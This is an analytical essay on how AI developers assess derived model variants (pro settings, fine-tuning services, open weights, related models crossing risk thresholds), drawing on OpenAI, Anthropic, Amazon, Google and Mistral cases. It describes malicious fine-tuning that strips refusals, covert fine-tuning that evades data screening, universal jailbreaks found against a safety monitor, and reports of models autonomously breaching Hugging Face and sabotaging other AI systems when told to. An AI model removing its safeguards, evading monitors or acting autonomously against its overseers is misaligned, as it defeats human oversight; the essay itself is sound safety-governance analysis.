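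The argument is sound if the original tests allowed for it, and some evidence from mathematics suggests that they could. *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* reports that GPT-5.4 reached 38% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, when it had ten attempts at a high reasoning setting, and that GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 38% on the hardest tier. The figures are not quite comparable, because a model with ten attempts gets credit if any of them is right, whereas Pro has to settle on one answer. Still, a developer that had tested GPT-5.4 with ten attempts would not have been surprised by Pro's score.

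OpenAI later resumed explaining its approach in the GPT-5.5 system card, which sets out an explicit proxy method for the Pro version, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. For the GPT-6 models' pro mode, a curve of results across reasoning levels would be more informative than a proxy, as long as it includes the most expensive mode on sale.

Outsiders can learn less from Google's published results. Google DeepMind puts its full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. In July 2026 its page on the Frontier Safety Framework listed one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro, and none for Flash, its faster and cheaper line, or Deep Think, its longer-thinking mode. The framework does not require Google to check a Flash model that is below the frontier. Whether Deep Think needs a full assessment may depend on whether Google counts it as a new frontier model or a later version of Pro.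 Google could avoid that question by testing Pro with as much inference compute as Deep Think uses. Its rule on suitable elicitation arguably requires this.

### How much extra computation can help

The simplest way to use more computation is to repeat the attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. GPT-5's mini model broke into one network on the cyber range in 2 of 30 attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 56% in 12 attempts and 97% in 50. Real attempts are not fully independent, and two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but repeated attempts can still make an unreliable skill fairly dependable.

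Extra attempts can also reveal a skill that a shorter test missed. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed the same scenario in all 16 of its original attempts. When OpenAI gave it 30 attempts, it succeeded once. A system with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail 16 times in a row more than half the time, so the original result was weak evidence that ChatGPT agent lacked the skill.

For this reason, OpenAI's main cyber measure for GPT-5 was whether a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. This covers much of what a pro setting adds, but not all of it, because a single long attempt can succeed where many short ones fail. Repetition also doesn't help if the chance of success is practically zero, as it may have been for the thinking model on the unaided cyber range.

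Extra attempts probably help an attacker more in hacking than in biology. A hacker usually knows at once when an exploit has worked and can discard the failures. Someone with twelve different answers to a question about growing a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which is right. A pro setting can help by choosing among the answers, but only as well as the model can judge them. An attacker also cannot always make as many attempts as a tester, because failed attacks on a real network can alert its defenders and repeated dangerous requests can alert the model's developer.

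Longer individual answers can matter just as much, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. A threshold decision based on one setting could therefore be wrong, particularly if the developer later lets the model write more.

METR's 2025 evaluation of the GPT-5 thinking model suggests a way to decide which versions need a full assessment. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3. According to OpenAI, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through autonomous action, and that this would probably remain true after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A developer that stated such a margin for each finding could measure how much a pro setting or a new small model improved on the tested one, and repeat the full assessment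 only if the gain exceeded the margin.

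## What changes when users can fine-tune a model or download it?

A developer can test its own small models and pro settings before selling them, but it can't test versions that users will make later, so it has to estimate how dangerous those could become. How hard this is depends on what users can do to the weights and whether the developer can monitor and stop them.

### Locked models, fine-tuning services and open weights

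OpenAI's Astra is a locked model, which means customers can prompt it and connect it to tools, but only OpenAI can change its weights. A fine-tuning service gives customers more control. They upload examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them and runs it on its own servers. With open weights, users can download the model and train it on whatever they like.

| | Locked model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
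|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights | The developer | Customers, within the developer's limits | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| What the developer can monitor | Prompts and answers | Training data, prompts and answers | Nothing that happens on users' own machines |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes, including customers' versions | No, it can only stop offering new downloads |

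Being able to withdraw a model matters because its assessment can turn out to be wrong. If OpenAI discovered that Astra had more biological knowledge than its tests had shown, it could add filters or take the model offline. If it discovered the same about gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model, it could do little more than warn people. This is partly why OpenAI's framework lists both enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can require a new assessment.

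A developer has less control over its model when customers use it through another company's cloud, where the safeguards may differ. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how models that needed ASL-3 safeguards would meet the same deployment standard on such clouds.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a team at the company tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that this practice missed the main danger, because a determined attacker would change the model first.

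They therefore made several modified versions through what they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They did not try to maximise the model's capability for AI self-improvement, because it was far from High and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change it much.

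The team compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI could do little after the release, so it gave more weight than usual to how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

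Removing the refusals was easy. The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it always refused, while the biology version scored above the approximate expert score of 20%.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
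| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
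| Cyber range without hints | Both solved nothing | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four of the biology tests. On the team's own biology tests, the model scored much higher after fine-tuning, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below the expert score of 54% on finding errors in published protocols.

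Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused these tests. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agentic work. None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points.

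The team concluded that the modified models were less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High. They thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How much margin the study found

The result is more reassuring for cybersecurity than for biology. OpenAI had thought o3 was close to the High threshold in biology, and had treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. A modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so it was probably not far below the threshold either. In cybersecurity, o3 was well below High and gpt-oss was even weaker.

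A real attacker might also do better than OpenAI's team. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolding simple, and that further pretraining might have added knowledge that their methods could not. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, though they expected the final model to have similar capabilities. But few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or training software, so the study probably overestimated what most of them could do at the time.

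That advantage will shrink as training methods and scaffolding improve. When a better method appears, a developer can retest a locked model and add safeguards if necessary. It can also retest an open model, but it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. An open model's margin below the threshold therefore has to stay large enough for as long as people might want to use the model.

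Open weights also make repeated attempts safer for an attacker, because the model's developer can't see attempts run on a private machine. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

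The study's comparison with other open models errs in the other direction, because the team did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. With that fine-tuning, their capabilities may have been closer to those of gpt-oss, or above them, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller than the scores suggest.

### Fine-tuning services and Anthropic's headroom

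A company that offers fine-tuning has to make a similar estimate, though it can correct its mistakes. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left headroom, or a safety margin, for changes that customers or thieves might make in the months after testing. A model could pass a comprehensive assessment only if it was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible methods of improving it.

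Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, and customers could add ten points by fine-tuning it before the next assessment. A model that scored 65 when Anthropic tested it would pass, but one that scored 75 would need stronger safeguards because fine-tuning could raise its score to 85.

Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to know whether the gain will be two points, ten or thirty. Its policy asked only for informal forecasts of how much scores would rise, through further training and better elicitation, before the next round of tests. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss suggest that using the same allowance for every area would not work well, since fine-tuning helped a great deal on some biology tests and hardly at all on hacking. The gain probably depends on how much the developer has already trained the model in that area and how much ability its refusals were hiding.

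A period of months makes sense for a fine-tuning service, because Anthropic could test the model again and change or close the service if customers were making the model too capable. It makes less sense for theft, because a thief keeps the weights after the next assessment and can go on improving them.

Anthropic was more pessimistic about models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Before deploying one, it had to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from it. Anthropic did not rule out releasing the weights or giving untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning, but it warned in another footnote that either might make this test "difficult or impossible" to pass, because fine-tuning would probably make it easy to remove the safeguards.

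The word "unmoderated" allows for a service that screens customers' training data and monitors the models they make. But such screening can fail. Halawi and colleagues, in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless, and the resulting model acted on disguised harmful requests 99% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume it will recognise a malicious customer from the data they upload. The attack targeted the model's safeguards, so it doesn't show that customers can add dangerous skills through a service.

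A developer could test its service by acting as such a customer, fine-tuning a model through the ordinary product with the ordinary screening switched on, and then repeating both the refusal tests and the dangerous-capability tests. The gpt-oss study did the equivalent for open weights. Testing a fine-tuning service could require less work, because the customer can use only the training methods the developer offers.

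Amazon's customers can also make new variants by distillation. According to Amazon's technical report on Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time, customers can use the model to create customised versions of three other Nova models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's assessment of Nova Premier for critical risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons.

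The teacher model's risk assessment is useful evidence about its students because it gives a rough upper limit on the skills that distillation alone can pass on. It is weaker evidence if customers add their own specialist data, and it does not show that a student will refuse the same requests. A student will refuse them only if its training includes refusals, or if it could already refuse before distillation and keeps that ability.

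The evidence would be even weaker if a developer let customers start from an intermediate checkpoint, because their models would not be built from the finished model the developer tested. A checkpoint saved before safety training may never have learned to refuse dangerous requests. By adding their own data at that stage, customers could also influence what the model knows, not just how it behaves. To cover this case, the developer would have to assess the checkpoint itself, after training it enough to follow instructions, and then test how far additional training could change it.

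### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo

Two large open-weight releases in late 2026 show how quickly the version people can download may diverge from the one others have tested. On 6 October the French company Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It planned to publish the weights after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

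Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. According to Mistral's announcement, the preview scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and the released model scored 41%.

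The downloadable model was therefore a derived variant of the preview, and noticeably better at some tasks. If the outside testers had access only to the preview, their findings would have described a weaker model than the one Mistral released. Mistral could have avoided this problem by giving the testers the final weights before release, or by repeating the most important tests on the final model.

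Mistral cites the model's refusal of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests as evidence of its safety. That was the highest rate the company measured among open models. The figure is useful to a business that wants to offer the model to its own customers, but much less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do, as the gpt-oss study showed by reducing refusals to almost nothing.

Mistral Large 4 would keep its cybersecurity skills if a user removed its refusals. It scored 51% on an index that measures how well a model can find vulnerabilities in code, confirm that they are real and repair them. A defender needs all three skills, and an attacker needs the first two. It is unclear whether Mistral assessed a modified version before the release, or which thresholds it would have applied.

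Amazon released Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Its licence lets people fine-tune, modify and sell the model but forbids them to deliberately bypass its safeguards. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face by the next day. Anyone who uses one breaks the licence, but Amazon has no technical means of stopping them.

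*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. The number doesn't show how many are capable enough to be dangerous, and the platform removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. But a developer that releases the weights of a popular model should expect a version without refusals to appear almost immediately.

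Ergo's size limits who can run it. Cornelißen notes that the smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four or eight of the latest data-centre chips, depending on the type. That is too much for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. Someone could also distil Ergo into a smaller model, though it would probably lose some skill.

Amazon has applied its framework for severe risks, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, to Nova Premier and to a smaller model, Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the second assessment. It is unclear whether Amazon assessed Ergo in the same way, or tested a version of it without safeguards. The Nova results would be a poor substitute unless Amazon could show that Ergo was no more capable than those models in the relevant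 areas.

Ergo's coding ability is a good reason to test it for cybersecurity in particular. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of a private set of software-engineering tasks from Amazon's businesses, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4, an earlier model. Coding ability is not the same as hacking ability, and Amazon's thresholds may differ from OpenAI's, but a model this good at software engineering might well be dangerous if a skilled attacker used it.

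Amazon could argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that releasing Ergo adds little to what attackers already have. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 77.9%. If Kimi also at least matches Ergo at hacking, withholding Ergo would do little to limit attackers who could download Kimi.

The argument has some merit for any single release, but developers can keep reusing it. Once Ergo is public, the next developer can compare its model with Ergo, and the one after that can do the same. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical in this way without any of them making a clear jump. They therefore recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. In practice, a developer would need to set a capability level above which it would not release the weights,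 whatever its competitors had done.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

An attacker can train away a model's refusals much faster than they can teach it a new subject. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing the relevant documents from the pretraining data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models that knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. The filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.

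This is a much stronger result than any refusal rate, though the attack was small by the standards of the gpt-oss study. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this attack needed roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern data-centre chip could do that in less than a day. An attacker with millions of dollars could afford far more computation but might struggle to find much more relevant text.

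OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It filtered harmful biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets by about half. It did not make the same cuts for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. When OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they performed about equally well on biology, so the cuts seem to have made little difference.

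The two findings are compatible. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half as much material about a subject can still learn most of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove all of the dangerous material. OpenAI's tests may also depend more on general reasoning, which filtering leaves intact. In addition, gpt-oss-120b is about seventeen times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains, or relearn it faster, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment at full size before relying on its results.

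O'Brien and colleagues found that even their thoroughly filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. This weakness matters for agents, and web browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology after malicious fine-tuning. Filtering might therefore protect well against a novice who relies on the model's memory, but less well against someone who knows which papers to look for.

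Filtering is also less promising for cybersecurity. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because it lacked general skills such as planning and persistence, not specialist knowledge that a developer could have filtered out. Companies want those general skills in a coding model, and much of the technical knowledge that helps an attacker find a vulnerability also helps a programmer fix it. If a modified version of an open coding model did badly on safety tests before release, the developer might have no good way to make the model safe except to keep its weights private.

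## What happens when a derived variant crosses a threshold its parent did not?

A developer can treat a new variant more strictly than the models it came from. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology after judging the related model o3 to be below High. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity after judging its earlier coding models to be below High. Both times, it added safeguards to the new variant and announced no change to the older models' ratings.

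### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it expected its models to reach the High threshold in biology "in the near future". ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as a new model in the same family as o3. It could research a subject across many sources, operate a web browser and run code at a command line, so both the training and the tools had changed. OpenAI does not say whether it trained the agent from o3's own weights. If it did, footnote 6 of its framework would ordinarily have let OpenAI presume that the agent was below High.

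OpenAI's automated tests gave little reason to change the rating. A helpful-only version of the agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored highest at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert's 42%. In April, a helpful-only o3 had scored 43% on that test. OpenAI then did more to exclude answers the model could have found online, and o3's score also fell below the median expert's. On this test, the evidence of danger was slightly weaker in July than it had seemed in April.

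People who worked with the agent found more cause for concern. SecureBio judged it roughly as capable as o3 on most tasks, but better at those that required combining several sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5, though SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. SecureBio also found that the agent could handle long, multi-part requests in one go and got past an error that had stopped earlier models on a test of obtaining a pathogen. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months.

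OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the agent as High because its recent models had already been close to the threshold, and several gains that each looked minor could together take a model across it. This decision avoids the mistake of comparing each new version only with the one before. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

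If the agent was only slightly ahead of o3 and OpenAI could not rule out that the agent was High, how confident could OpenAI be that o3 was not? The system card does not revisit o3's rating, and it labels o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology". The new safeguards covered all of the agent's traffic.

The difference in protection was smaller than the ratings suggest, because OpenAI had launched o3 and o4-mini with a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology. In a simulation using 309 unsafe conversations from red-teamers, the monitor missed four. But real attackers would change their approach after being blocked, and the simulation did not allow for that. In August OpenAI gave GPT-5's thinking model the same High treatment as the agent.

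### The Codex line

OpenAI tunes its Codex models for programming and released the first of the GPT-5 generation, GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025. That November, it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, and does not identify any one model as its parent.

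| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | December 2025 | By January 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Type | Coding | General-purpose | Coding | Coding |
| OpenAI's cyber range | 60% | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | Not reported | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Not reported | 80% | 75% | 72% |
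| Irregular: avoiding detection | Not reported | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Cybersecurity decision | Below High | Below High | Below High | High, as a precaution |
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | No | No | No | Yes |

By February the cyber range had 15 scenarios, and a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The 47% pass rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking is misleadingly low, because it counts the four newest scenarios as failures when OpenAI shows no result for the model on them. It passed seven of the other 11, or 64%.

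OpenAI considers a model for High only if it passes thresholds on three tests: the cyber range, a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The range gives the best evidence of a real advance. In one scenario, the model noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used a flaw in it to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them which memory addresses to use.

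The other two tests showed much less change. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the hacking challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, against 87%. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, and CVE-Bench is its test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so a three-point gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance. If GPT-5.2-Codex was rated below High because of its CVE-Bench score, that decision was very close.

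Results from Irregular, a security company, raise a similar doubt about the general-purpose model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge on another Irregular test, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. Still, these results give little support for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and GPT-5.2 Thinking as below High. OpenAI ended this difference in treatment in March, when it gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the safeguards for High cyber capability.

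OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use with automated systems, and penalized suspicious accounts. Customers who often used the model for risky security work had to verify their identity. OpenAI also sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. Rerouting achieves little if the substitute is nearly as good at hacking, so this measure makes the ratings of older related models more important.

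OpenAI also tested the safeguards partly on older related models. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor while it was attached to versions of GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thought a newer model would probably not change the results much. It released GPT-5.3-Codex before fixing all the weaknesses, reasoning that an attacker would still have to get past the other safeguards. The UK's AISI tested the new model with the monitor attached and developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

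### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging the developer's work. The safeguards OpenAI had added dealt mainly with misuse by customers. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may also have broken a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

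The dispute is about how to read a table in OpenAI's framework that lists the risk and required safeguards for each threshold. For a model at High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI said that it meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that its wording was ambiguous.

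OpenAI's reading fits the risk it was describing but fits the rest of the framework less well. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. An autonomous model that was High in cybersecurity would already need that report, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little unless it also covered less autonomous models. This isn't conclusive, because the autonomy entry describes only a "potential response", and company policies are often repetitive.

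OpenAI could not easily have argued that it had met the stricter requirement. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but it reviewed that use only afterwards, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Its defence therefore depended on how it interpreted the framework and on its finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

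That finding was rather weak. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, found it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

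OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it required evidence before treating the model as autonomous. Its tests of autonomy were weaker than its tests of cybersecurity, so it had more reason to be cautious about autonomy. OpenAI did have some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception, although the model was very good at sabotaging other AI systems when told to.

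OpenAI wrote in February that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. In July 2025, an outside researcher's forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, had called the trigger for misalignment safeguards ambiguous and noted that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy. OpenAI could have clarified the rule before any model reached High in cybersecurity, but it published its interpretation in the system card of the first model affected. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

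OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

The group renewed its criticism in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. It argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of long-range autonomy as its reason for leaving out the safeguards.

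Both the legal document and OpenAI's practice have since changed. In May OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as its framework under the California law. Its upper two cyber tiers closely match High and Critical but don't list required safeguards, so a similar complaint about a later model would need a different basis. According to EconoTimes, by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. This monitoring applies whether or not a model has long-range autonomy, and it covers much of what the February dispute was about.

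### Do older relatives need another look?

OpenAI's framework applies to new and updated deployments. An older model that stays on sale unchanged is neither, so the framework does not clearly require OpenAI to retest it when one of its variants crosses a threshold.

In practice, OpenAI has retested some older models for comparison. It ran o3 and o4-mini on a harder set of hacking challenges when it assessed ChatGPT agent. It also reports results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex on the four scenarios it added to the cyber range for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models failed all four, which is good evidence that they were less capable than GPT-5.3-Codex. Given its results with Irregular, GPT-5.2 Thinking was probably the related model that most needed the same check, but OpenAI reports no results for it on these scenarios.

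A sensible rule would be to give every closely related model still in use the same tests that revealed the crossing. This would take little effort if the tests were automated. In biology, where the strongest evidence came from experts working with ChatGPT agent, a developer might have to ask a few of them to try the same tasks with the older model.

A model's rating can also affect later decisions about other models. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 largely because it was similar to Sonnet 4, although Anthropic had already raised Sonnet 4.5 to ASL-3. If Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 4, it could have repeated the mistake with Haiku 4.5. Google has published too little about its individual variants for a similar comparison.

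Whether older models in the same family need reassessment also depends on why the developer classified the new one differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), but in the system card OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. Customers get the same safeguards either way. A clear jump in test scores is a reason to think the older models are still below the threshold. But if the developer has only become less sure that its tests can rule out danger, the same doubt may apply to the older models.

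A precautionary rating also tends to carry over to later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so for other models in the GPT-5 series, even though the new model still scored below the median expert at finding errors in published protocols. Carrying the rating over is safe, but it may restrict some biologists because of a danger OpenAI has never demonstrated.

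### How quickly must a developer respond?

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at High. Under the framework, OpenAI should also start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. OpenAI did this in both sequences. It was already increasing its investment in biological safeguards in April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT agent, and it spent months preparing the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

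A model that reaches Critical needs a faster response because it can be dangerous before release. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used it with tools. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused on 18 August, while others that met new security requirements continued. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

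It is unclear whether this partial pause met the requirement to halt development. OpenAI could resume once it had specified a suitable standard, which it was writing itself. But it acted on a provisional finding more than three weeks before confirming it. Waiting for confirmation would have left a model that was probably Critical running under weaker controls.

A developer has less time to respond if it discovers the crossing after release, since customers are already using the model. GPT-5.6 Sol may be the closest OpenAI has come to this. OpenAI was already selling Sol as a High model when it disclosed that Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had taken part in the Hugging Face breach. In a July article, Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the attack appeared to reach the Critical threshold. The founder of The Midas Project agreed, but noted that the definition of Critical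 refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach might not meet that condition.

The attack is weaker evidence about Sol alone than about the two models together, because the unreleased model may have done the hardest parts. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether either model was Critical. Its August rating of an updated Sol relied partly on a comparison with the July model, and that comparison would not have revealed a mistake in the July rating.

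If OpenAI had concluded that Sol was Critical, its framework would have given it little guidance on what to do about the copies customers were already using. The framework provides for a review when safeguards are not working as expected, but safeguards can work as designed and still be inadequate if they were built for a less capable model.

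## Does a version with fewer restrictions need its own assessment?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one set of capability tests can serve both. But Anthropic needs separate evidence that each version's safeguards work, because Fable relies mainly on blocking dangerous requests, while Mythos relies more on limiting who can make them.

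### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

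Anthropic's system card for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows that the company chose which version to test based on what it wanted to find out.

| Question | Version tested | Does the result apply to the other version? |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help make biological or chemical weapons? | Mythos 5.1, and an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Yes, because the weights are the same |
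| Can it automate AI research? | Mythos 5.1 | Yes, for the same reason |
| How does it respond to ordinary harmful requests? | Mythos 5.1 | Roughly, though Fable 5.1 may block more |
| Is it misaligned? | Mythos 5.1 | Mostly, though Fable 5.1's safeguards can affect its behaviour |
| Can attackers get past the public cyber safeguards? | Fable 5.1 | No |

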